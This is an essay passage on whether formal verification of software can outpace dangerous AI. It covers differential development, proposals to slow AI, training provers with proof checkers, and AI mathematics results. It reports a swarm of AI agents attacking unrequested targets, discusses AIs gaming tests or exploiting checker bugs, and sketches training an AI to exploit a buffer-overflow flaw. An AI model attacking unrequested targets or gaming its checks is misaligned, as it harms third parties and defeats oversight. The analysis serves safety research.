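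Dougherty is betting that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it becomes unstoppable. He thinks hardened infrastructure would slow down an AI that was trying to take over, but he doesn't expect verified software to contain an arbitrarily intelligent one.

### If AI became excellent at proof tomorrow

Suppose that tomorrow an AI could quickly prove any true statement about a program, as long as a proof of reasonable length exists. The argument about time would be weaker but would still hold, because defenders would still have to write specifications and install the verified software. The same AI would also help attackers, because a failed proof often points to a flaw. For example, the step where the proof of the copy routine gets stuck gives an attacker a good hint about which values of n to send.

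Better proving also doesn't help when the theorem is false. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a January 2026 essay, suggests that a mistake in a proof is more likely than an ordinary bug to mean that the goal is unachievable. Someone then has to change the program or decide to ask for something else. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer and a human check the question, and thinks that deciding what to ask may be the part people can't outsource.

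Dickson's argument about coverage would still hold almost entirely for biology and human behaviour, because scientists don't know enough about how either works. It would be somewhat weaker where scientists already have a sound model but can't do the calculations.

Only part of Hatfield-Dodds's argument would still hold. His concern about how people should spend their time would carry less weight for software, because proofs would now take very little of that time. Engineers would do the threat modelling he recommends and then give the resulting specification to the AI. For an AI system acting freely in the world, they would still have to show that their model of the world was accurate, and a better prover wouldn't help much with that.

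## The view that deliberate investment can choose the order

Optimists and sceptics mostly disagree about when verification and danger will arrive. A third group is more interested in how far people can move those dates. They think funders and governments can speed up protective technologies, slow down dangerous ones, or both, so that protection comes first. This strategy is called *differential development*.

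### From Bostrom's principle to defensive acceleration

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, because too many independent powers could build it. A ban that is occasionally broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but one violation of a ban on self-replicating weapons could be fatal. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive.

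His main example was nanotechnology, where he wanted defences in place before many independent groups could attack. So from the start, the principle was about when defences are deployed. He also noted that work which advances offence and defence equally is "neutral" for security, unless a responsible country does it and gains a lead.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into advice for research funders and regulators. They sort the relevant technologies into four categories:

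- *Risk-increasing* technologies do harm or could cause a catastrophe.
- *Safety* technologies modify a risk-increasing technology to make it less harmful.
- *Defensive* technologies reduce the risk without modifying the technology that causes it.
- *Substitute* technologies offer similar benefits with less risk.

A proof about an encryption library is defensive because it doesn't change the attacking AI. The verified conventional programs that Tegmark and Omohundro want to use instead of neural networks would be substitutes. A gatekeeper is arguably a safety technology, because it changes what the AI can do.

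Sandbrink and colleagues have clean energy in mind as a precedent. Solar modules have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of total shipments, according to *Differential Technology Development*, a separate chapter by their co-author Sandberg. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to about 11% of its starting value. The price decline is an encouraging sign of what sustained investment can do, but it took decades.

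Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought similar ideas to a wider audience. Fortune (2023) describes his essay *My techno-optimism* as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) defines *defensive acceleration* as building technologies that favour defenders without giving central authorities more power. He wants to favour defenders because, when attacking is easy, somebody can pose as everyone's protector and then stay in charge permanently. He doesn't want to rely on central authorities because they are often dangerous themselves. For example, he says research funded by major governments may have started the Covid pandemic.

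### Why formal verification looks like a good candidate

Buterin wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". A proof has this property, since nobody has to trust its author. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* reports that in May 2026 he was much more optimistic than people who think AI bug-finding will make secure code impossible, and that he named AI-assisted formal verification as a major reason. He proposed a verified core for the most important parts of a system and sandboxes for the rest.

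Formal verification mostly meets Sandberg's criteria for a successful technological fix, though his chapter doesn't discuss it. He expects a fix to work best when it acts directly on the cause of the problem, when people can judge the result by fairly unambiguous criteria, and when a standard technical core already exists to improve on. A proof that a program never writes out of bounds rules out the flaw itself, a checker can confirm the proof, and tools such as Lean already exist. Verified software is also cheap to copy.

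Critics of steering technology object that its effects are hard to predict and that the people doing the steering have motives of their own. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* makes both arguments, according to a commenter who found them too weak to justify charging ahead. Effects can indeed be hard to predict. Sandberg recounts how Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, which American engineers then used to design a stealth bomber. It is much easier to predict that a software library without memory errors will be harder to attack.

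### Is the order already settled?

A more basic objection is technological determinism. Bostrom's *technology completion conjecture* holds that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, favouring one technology over another may seem pointless.

Sandberg replies that the conjecture does not determine the order in which technologies arrive, and that the order can matter enormously. For example, he sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

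This is a good reply for technology in general, but it is weaker for AI. Sandberg's argument relies partly on many technologies developing slowly and independently. AI's abilities to prove things about code and to attack it are both improving quickly and draw on much of the same skill, so a funder may not be able to advance one much more than the other. How quickly a water utility installs new software depends much less on AI, so a funder should have more freedom to change the deployment date.

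### An invented example with three levers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI becomes able to verify one kind of pump controller at month 6, proofs exist for the controllers in use by month 18, and every operator is running a proved version by month 42. If an AI that can cause a catastrophe by attacking the old controllers appears at month 24, protection comes 18 months late.

A funder could pay for better provers, which would bring the capability date forward by three months. It could pay for faster installation, which would halve the 24-month rollout. Or it could support measures that delay the dangerous AI by a year. The last column below gives the average time an operator is exposed to the dangerous AI, assuming operators switch over at a steady rate.

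| What changes | Deployment (month) | Danger (month) | Protection arrives | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 | 24 | 18 months late | 6.8 months |
| Capability 3 months earlier | 39 | 24 | 15 months late | 4.7 months |
| Rollout halved | 30 | 24 | 6 months late | 1.5 months |
| Danger a year later | 42 | 36 | 6 months late | 0.8 months |
| Earlier capability, halved rollout | 27 | 24 | 3 months late | 0.4 months |
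| Earlier capability, later danger | 39 | 36 | 3 months late | 0.2 months |
| Halved rollout, later danger | 30 | 36 | 6 months early | none |

No single lever puts protection before danger, and the only pair that does is the faster rollout with the later danger. But the levers can do a lot of good without changing the order. For example, halving the rollout time cuts the average exposure by more than three-quarters.

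Saving a month at any stage brings deployment forward by a month. Better provers would save little time on the controllers. Even if an AI could write all the proofs overnight, starting today, the 24-month rollout would finish just as the danger arrived. For a phone app that updates itself within days, almost all of the delay comes before the proofs exist, so better provers would be the defenders' best investment.

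### When money for provers doesn't help

The funder in the example might gain less than three months. If AI companies would have reached the capability at month 4 without any grant, a grant that brings it forward to month 3 gains only one month. This is a good reason to follow Sandberg's advice and look for neglected, unglamorous work. In verification, that probably means writing specifications for old industrial software and keeping proofs up to date, since companies already have plenty of reasons to build an AI that is good at mathematics.

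The money might also speed up the danger. An AI that gets better at proving things about code may also get better at finding flaws to exploit. If training the prover brings the danger forward by three months too, from month 24 to month 21, deployment at month 39 is still 18 months late. This is Bostrom's "neutral" case, and the funder gains nothing. If the danger moves forward by only one month, the funder still gains two months. Sandberg expects differential development to work less well for general-purpose technologies because they have a complicated mixture of good and bad effects.

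One possible reply is that a modest research programme adds very little to the danger, because AI companies are training their systems on mathematics and code anyway. That may be true, but it would also mean that the programme does very little to improve the provers.

A better reply is that faster AI can help defenders more because they have more work left to do. Bostrom similarly argued that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous interval between the first nanotechnology weapons and adequate defences. Suppose better AI brings both the verification capability and the danger forward by three months, and also halves the year of work needed to turn that capability into proofs. The proofs are then finished at month 9 and deployed by month 33. The danger arrives at month 21, so protection is 12 months late instead of 18. This depends on AI speeding up the defenders' work enough to matter,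 and AI probably can't do much about an operator who won't shut down a pump.

The most convincing reply to the spillover objection is to spend the money on things that don't make AI more capable. A specification for a pump controller might give an attacker a few hints, but paying an operator to install the verified version won't teach any AI to break into software. The objection is therefore strong against training better provers but fairly weak against most of the other work.

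Finally, verified systems have to be deployed. Sandberg gives an example of how this can fail. In the 1960s the United States required electronic locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use, but military resentment delayed them for many years, and the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros. Buterin proposes making owners and operators liable for equipment that an AI takes over in a catastrophic attack, which would give a utility a reason to install verified controllers. A more hopeful precedent is the effort by the NSA, Google and others to deploy quantum-resistant encryption before quantum computers can break today's encryption.

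### Buying time by slowing AI down

Buterin found one criticism of defensive acceleration most compelling, which is that there may not be time for it. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence comes three years after that, people must slow down the bad technologies as well as speed up the good ones. His preferred answer is liability. If that isn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. One way to do this is to build industrial AI hardware that stops working unless three international bodies approve its operation every week.

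Dario Amodei, the head of the leading AI company Anthropic, has since called for a slowdown of similar length in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons why AI companies should improve their models more slowly. AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

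Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He now thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He wants to spend that time mainly on *alignment*, or getting AI to behave as people intend. The delay would also help an operator who was halfway through installing verified controllers, though it would do very little for one who responded by postponing the work.

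In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legislation that includes a speed limit. Under this limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees, coordination between AI companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

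This would probably gain much less than a year. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that such a waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version, which would cause a delay of about two weeks if developers kept it up throughout. Delaying a training run by six weeks while other research continued would set dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days. These are uncertain model outputs, and automating AI research isn't the same as attacking a pump. Still, a two-month delay in the invented example moves the danger only to month 26. Even with the rollout time halved, protection would come four months late.

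### Rivals who don't cooperate

The problem with a longer delay is that rivals may not slow down. Buterin himself warns that slowing technology is unstable because whoever cheats the most gets ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei about the need to pace frontier AI development. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

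The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that America has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and other ways to restrain China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. Both could be right, since the lead could be long enough for some extra months of caution but much too short for several years.

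Speeding up protection needs far less agreement than slowing down AI development. If each of 20 funders independently has a 10% chance of backing a verification project, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. If a slowdown works only when all of 20 AI developers comply, and each independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that they all do is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Sandberg makes this point without the numbers, and it is a strong practical argument for starting with verification.

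He also warns that differential development fails when people see the situation as zero-sum. Proofs about widely used open-source software protect rivals as well, so most governments have little reason to object, though a government that relies on software flaws to spy on its rivals might.

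## Do skills with an automatic checker improve fastest?

One argument against paying for better provers is that AI companies will build them anyway. A company can train an AI to write proofs with very little human help, because a proof checker can mark every attempt. If AI learns fastest where a machine can mark its work, it should become good at proofs early, perhaps before it acquires most dangerous capabilities.

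This argument depends on automatic checking speeding up learning, which it probably does. It also depends on dangerous skills being harder to check automatically than proofs, which isn't true of breaking into software.

### How AlphaProof learns from a proof checker

In *reinforcement learning*, an AI makes many attempts at a task and each attempt earns a reward. Training then makes the AI more likely to repeat whatever earned high rewards. Google DeepMind (2024) used this method for AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, and published the details in *Nature* in November 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it works roughly like this:

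1. A language model called the *formalizer* translates mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean. This is an example of *autoformalization*, and it supplied about 80 million problems.
2. A separate model, the *solver*, tries to prove each statement. It chooses a *tactic*, which is a command for one step of a proof, such as "split this into two cases". Lean carries out the tactic and returns whatever still needs proving. The solver then chooses another tactic, and a search explores the promising sequences.
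3. If Lean accepts the finished proof, the attempt earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns 0.
4. Training adjusts the solver to favour the tactics that led to accepted proofs. The improved solver then returns to step 2.

DeepMind adapted the method from AlphaZero, its earlier system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

Retraining matters because a proof needs many good steps in a row. Suppose a proof takes ten tactics, and the solver picks a suitable one 30% of the time. Then an attempt succeeds with probability $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. If practice on easier problems raises the 30% to 60%, the probability becomes $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The solver now needs about 165 attempts on average instead of 170,000. (A real search does better than this because it can go back after a bad step.)

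If the solver never succeeds, every reward is 0 and it has nothing to learn from. AlphaProof gets around this on very hard problems by generating variations of the problem and training on them until it can solve the original. It did this during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO* explains that this extra training applies only to the problem at hand. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the researchers note limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

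AlphaProof's formalizer doesn't have to translate accurately. If a problem asks for a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and the formalizer writes "the sum of two even numbers is even" instead, the solver still gets a good problem to practise on. As Lemmata puts it, DeepMind "just needed a lot of problems stated in Lean". Verification engineers do need accurate translations. If they mistranslate a requirement for a pump controller, the resulting proof could be about the wrong thing.

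### Why ratings and tests teach less

Suppose an AI makes a million proof attempts. A mathematician who needs half an hour to read each one would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work, to mark them all. If Lean needs one second for each, 100 computers can check them all in under three hours. The checker can also produce error messages that help the AI improve its proofs. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes ProofNet++, a system that returns these messages to the language model so that it can correct itself.

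Accuracy may matter even more than cost. Suppose 1% of the AI's proofs are correct, and human raters accept all the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 proofs, they accept 100 correct ones and 495 wrong ones. About 83% of the rewards then go to wrong proofs, so the AI mostly learns to write proofs that look convincing.

Tests are much cheaper than human raters, but they have a similar weakness. The faulty copy routine with the check "n + 8 > 72" gave the right result on all six of the tester's values, so it would have earned full marks. An AI could write a program that recognizes those six values and does something useless with all the others. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder to cheat, because the AI has to prove that its code is correct in all cases. He hopes AI companies will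 train their models on ARIA's open-source verification tools.

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems chosen from a popular coding benchmark because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

Still, the checker only makes it hard to cheat on the proof. If the AI also writes the specification, it can choose a trivial one. If people write the specification carelessly, the AI can satisfy it with a routine that refuses every message. Millions of training attempts also amount to a search for bugs in the checker, and training would reward an AI for exploiting any it found.

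### Wei's claim about verifiable tasks

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, makes a much more general claim. He says that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. By "verifiable" he means that the task has five properties:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
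- Checking a solution takes at most a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse, so that the reward isn't just pass or fail.

A short Lean proof has the first four properties, though proofs about large programs can take much longer to check. It lacks the last, a graded score, because a proof is either valid or not, but Wei notes that one can average pass-or-fail results over many examples.

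At the other extreme, he points out that anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it was good for people. Some tasks fall between these extremes, and people can make them easier to verify by preparing aids in advance, such as an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

"Proportional" can't be literal, because nobody has a unit for measuring verifiability. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them so far. This supports the claim that AI can master verifiable tasks, but it provides little evidence about less verifiable tasks because, as Wei notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular.

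Comparing different measures would be more informative, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes close to doing so. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. All three focus on mathematics and programming, where correctness is easy to check automatically. The speed-up coincided with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of working before they answer and receive more reinforcement learning. Progress among these models was about two to three times as fast as among others.

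The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data and could have missed a change. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to write working code without external tools. A computer scores it too, so an automatic checker can't be sufficient for fast progress. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their training on this sort of task. Wei's claim is about how easily people could train an AI to do something, but whether they do so depends on what AI companies think is worth the money.

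Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a stronger prediction about software. By the end of 2026, it predicts, AI will succeed half the time on fairly difficult programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the results are easy and cheap to verify and the work needs little novel thinking. A commenter on the essay suggests another explanation for AI's performance so far, which is that these tasks are also easy to split among a huge team of people who know little about the whole project. If so, the longest tasks AI can really handle might be those that take a person a few days or a week.

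Both explanations predict rapid progress on formal proof, because people can usually split a large proof into smaller theorems and Lean can check each one separately. They give little reason to expect rapid progress on deciding what a power station's software should do, which requires someone to understand the whole station.

### Is the frontier getting smoother?

If AI learns fastest where checking is easy, its abilities should be uneven. They are, and this is usually called the *jagged frontier*. Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the term in a 2023 working paper about an experiment in which they randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work with or without GPT-4. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarizes the results. On product innovation tasks, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher.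 The researchers also set a brand strategy case in which an important clue was buried in interview notes. 84.5% of consultants without AI got the case right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short overview of how to prompt it.

So AI can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks about equally hard to people. An AI that can prove a theorem about a program won't necessarily notice that the theorem leaves something out.

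The frontier has certainly moved. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, by a co-author of the 2023 paper, notes that hard mathematics was famously beyond AI until recently. Whether the frontier is also getting smoother is a separate question, and Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each task $i$, they calculate how many standard deviations $z_i$ the AI is above or below the human average, and count anything beyond 3 as 3 (or beyond −3 as −3). The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of these scores:

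$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}.$$

If an AI is equally far above people at everything, J is 0. With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on a mathematics contest and −1.02 on visual puzzles, so its J was about 1.5. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, so its J was 0.91 and its performance was more even by this measure.

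This is weak evidence about verification because both tasks have answer keys. It shows an AI catching up on one easily checked skill but provides no evidence about skills without a checker. Morris and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration.

The cap of 3 can also hide growing unevenness. Suppose an AI's mathematics score rises from 3 to 6 while its score for judging specifications rises from −1 to 0. The real gap grows from 4 to 6, but the index falls from 2 to 1.5.

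Morris and colleagues expect the frontier to remain jagged, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced AI might eliminate its own weaknesses. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, also expects it to stay uneven for some time. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, she gives several reasons besides the difficulty of checking. An AI may lack context that nobody has written down. She describes, for example, a colleague who manages grant money through clumsy websites and out-of-date guidance, and has to know whom to ask for an exception. Other work involves opponents who try to make the AI fail, or equipment that somebody has to handle. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, robots still succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

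*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* raises the good objection that a task may look unverifiable today as much because of the limits of current models as because of the task itself. A future AI might become good at judging specifications because it understands software better, even if nobody builds a checker for them. But people would then have to trust the AI's judgment, which the proof checker let them avoid.

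### Exploits have a checker too

An AI can learn to attack software much as AlphaProof learned to prove theorems. For example, someone could install the faulty copy routine on a test machine and put a known value in the memory just past the buffer. The AI sends messages, and a script checks whether that value has changed. If the AI claims a length of 100, the routine rejects the message and the reward is 0. If it claims 4,294,967,290, adding 8 wraps around to 2, so the routine starts copying, which changes the value and earns a reward of 1.

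Exploits, which Wei doesn't discuss, fit his conditions about as well as proofs do. Whether an exploit worked is objective, a script can check it quickly, and thousands of test machines can run at once. Exploits fit his last condition better than proofs do, since crashing a program is partial progress towards reading its memory, which is partial progress towards taking control.

Exploits are also easier to check because the script only has to specify one thing that must not happen, while a proof needs a statement of everything that matters about the program's behaviour. An exploit runs on a real machine, whereas a proof is only as reliable as its model of the machine.

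Here is how this compares with some other tasks on both sides:

| Task | Automatic check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a program meets a specification | A proof checker accepts the proof | Mistakes in the specification or machine model |
| Exploit a program on a test machine | A script detects the break-in | Differences between the test machine and the target |
| Write a good specification | It rejects known bad programs and accepts known good ones | Any requirement nobody thought of |
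| Predict how a new DNA sequence affects people | None that is both quick and reliable | Most of what matters |
| Get from an office network to a utility's pumps | Partial, in a simulated network | Local equipment, and staff who notice |

The check on specifications is an example of the advance work that Wei recommends. An engineer could collect ten faulty versions of the copy routine, including one that leaks memory as Heartbleed did. The specification that restricts only writes would accept the leaky version, showing the engineer that the specification needs another clause. An AI could practise writing specifications against such a collection. But the collection is finite, so a specification could reject all ten versions and still allow a fault that nobody thought of, and attackers will look for such faults.

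METR, which measures AI abilities, warns in its *Research Update* (2025) that people may overestimate how useful AI is if they look only at tasks with automatic scores. It gives the quality of documentation as an example of something that's hard to score automatically. Writing a specification partly means documenting what people want, so a high score at proving could likewise make AI seem closer to verifying whole systems than it is.

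In biology, the lack of a quick check also limits attackers who want to design something new, because they too would have to test whether it works. It limits them much less if they only want an AI to explain what scientists already know.

### Faster proofs and faster attacks

In verification, automatic checking mainly speeds up finding proofs. It helps much less with deciding what to prove, and hardly at all with installing verified software. Its effect on the race between defenders and attackers depends on how much of each side's work has a good automatic check.

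Suppose a defender needs 4 months to write a specification, 12 to find a proof and 6 to install the result. An attacker needs 2 months to find and exploit a flaw, and 1 more to adapt the attack to a particular target. If training makes AI 100 times faster at proving and exploiting, the two stages that can be checked automatically, the defender's total falls from 22 months to about 10 and the attacker's from 3 months to about 1. The defender saves more months, but the attacker speeds up by a larger factor and still finishes first.

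Now suppose the attacker wants to cause a catastrophe, and needs 12 months after the first break-in to reach the pumps and damage them. The same training then cuts the attacker's total time only from 14 months to about 12, but cuts the defender's from 22 to 10, which puts the defender ahead.

These numbers are invented, but they show why neither side automatically has an advantage. Morris and colleagues observe that catastrophic actions rarely rely on one narrow skill, which suggests that attackers could also get stuck on the stages that have no checker. But they also warn that a sudden jump in AI's ability to find software flaws could compromise power grids or banks before defences mature. According to the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz, leading AI systems can already find and exploit flaws "with stunning speed".

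Metz also reports that training an AI to verify code is much harder than training it to prove mathematics. Software is messier, and each application needs its own specification, so good training problems are harder to produce.

Some specifications are the same for almost every program, though. "Never read or write outside the memory set aside for this" means much the same thing for a compression library as for a pump controller, and software can generate the exact statement for each program. An AI could therefore practise proving memory safety on an enormous amount of existing code, just as AlphaProof practised on 80 million mathematics problems. Automatic checking probably helps defenders most with memory safety, which covers both buffer overflows and leaks like Heartbleed. But a proof of memory safety wouldn't rule out other errors, such as a controller opening the wrong valve.

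## AI mathematics: results against forecasts, and the gap between informal and formal proof

Most of the evidence that AI can write long proofs comes from mathematics. The same evidence shows how accurately people forecast this ability and how much it depends on whether the proof is informal or formal. An *informal* proof is written in ordinary language and judged by human or AI readers, while a *formal* proof is written in a language such as Lean and checked by a program. The case for optimism about verification depends on formal proofs. If AI's formal proofs trailed its informal ones by years, the famous results of 2026 would be poor evidence that AI can soon verify critical systems.

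### What forecasters expected

Most of the well-known forecasts since 2021 expected slower progress than AI made. In *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt reported predictions he had commissioned from professional forecasters. One question was about MATH, a set of high-school competition problems with short final answers. The best AI at the time scored 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by June 2025. A Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022.

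The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is harder, because contestants must write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano used it to test their disagreement about whether AI progress comes in sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky expected, or fairly smoothly. In early 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave at most 8%. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked two panels a similar question that year, superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2.3%, and subject experts gave 8.6%.

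AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Stanford mathematician Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which was officially certified. Prediction markets had put the chance of gold that year at under 20%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, though the markets used slightly stricter criteria.

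Yudkowsky gave this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so it favours his view over Christiano's by a factor of at least two, and over the superforecasters' by a factor of about seven. One such result is not much evidence, but similar misses followed. In 2026, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. (These are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize.) The mathematician Terence Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, might come in 2050. A mathematician at Anthropic released such a proof in November 2026.

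Forecasters have also been much too optimistic. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. The first good candidate came in 1996, when a program called EQP settled an algebra question that had been open since the 1930s. Computers had helped to prove the four colour theorem in 1976, but Liu notes that people supplied the strategy and the machine worked through the cases. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had.

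| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: important new theorem by 1968 | 1996, on a generous reading | 28 years too early |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Far too low |
| The same forecasters: about 50% on MATH by June 2025 | June 2022 | 3 years too late |
| Yudkowsky, 2022: at least 16% chance of IMO gold by end of 2025 | July 2025 | Thought it unlikely |
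| Christiano, 2022: at most 8% chance of the same | July 2025 | Thought it very unlikely |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022: 2.3% (superforecasters) and 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 | Thought it very unlikely |
| Prediction markets, 2025: under 20% | July 2025 | Thought it unlikely |
| Superforecasters, 2026: 10% chance of another Millennium problem by end of year | November 2026 | Thought it unlikely |
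| Tao, 2026: Riemann hypothesis with AI, perhaps in 2050 | November 2026 | 24 years too late |

People tend to repeat the forecasts that AI overtook, so this table probably makes forecasters look worse than they were. Still, the recent errors are large and mostly in one direction.

Scores on Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, rose just as abruptly. The best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The later score is on a corrected version of the set, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections can explain very little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would have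 meant solving less than 9% of the remaining problems.

MATH and FrontierMath mostly test for a correct final answer, which an AI can sometimes reach through a bad argument. Results on the IMO and open research problems are better evidence of how well AI can write proofs.

### On competition problems, formal proof was ahead in 2024

In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, achieved the best AI result at the IMO. They solved four problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal standard, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean. No one had announced a comparable result from an AI working in ordinary language. But people had translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get nine hours in total.

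A year later the order reversed, and the informal result came first. OpenAI's model and Gemini Deep Think both wrote their 2025 proofs in ordinary language. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's model worked within the contest's time limits, without internet access or code. OpenAI announced the score on 19 July. Nine days later, on 28 July, Harmonic announced machine-checked solutions to the same number of problems by its system Aristotle, which did not have to meet the contest's time limits.

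Formal provers also weren't far behind informal ones on the Putnam competition, a twelve-problem exam for undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam with informal proofs. The next month ByteDance reported that Seed-Prover 1.5 had found Lean proofs for 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 exam within nine hours, while students get six hours. The two exams had different problems, so the comparison is only approximate.

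### AlphaProof Nexus and the Erdős problems

Competition organizers choose problems that have known solutions and can be solved in a few hours. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems without either guarantee, ranging from minor puzzles to famous conjectures.

Informal and formal AI worked together on several Erdős problems. Liu recounts that in January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro found the proofs and Aristotle translated them into Lean. Some of the results turned out not to be new. Problem 397, for example, had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's IMO team. A proof checker can't detect this because it only checks whether a proof is valid. Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, records that someone resolved problem 707 even earlier, in October 2025, with a "vibe-coded" Lean proof, meaning that an AI wrote the code.

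DeepMind tried both approaches on a large scale. Its informal research agent, Aletheia, autonomously solved four problems in a study of 700 that a public database listed as open. DeepMind reported these solutions around the turn of the year. The study counted 13 successes in total, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate. Some of the 13 were existing solutions that the AI found in the literature, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

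The formal attempt was AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind published in May 2026. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues observe that language models make too many mistakes for mathematicians to rely on them. They therefore had agents search directly for Lean proofs. They call this the first large-scale test of the method on open problems. Their best agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, about 2.5%.

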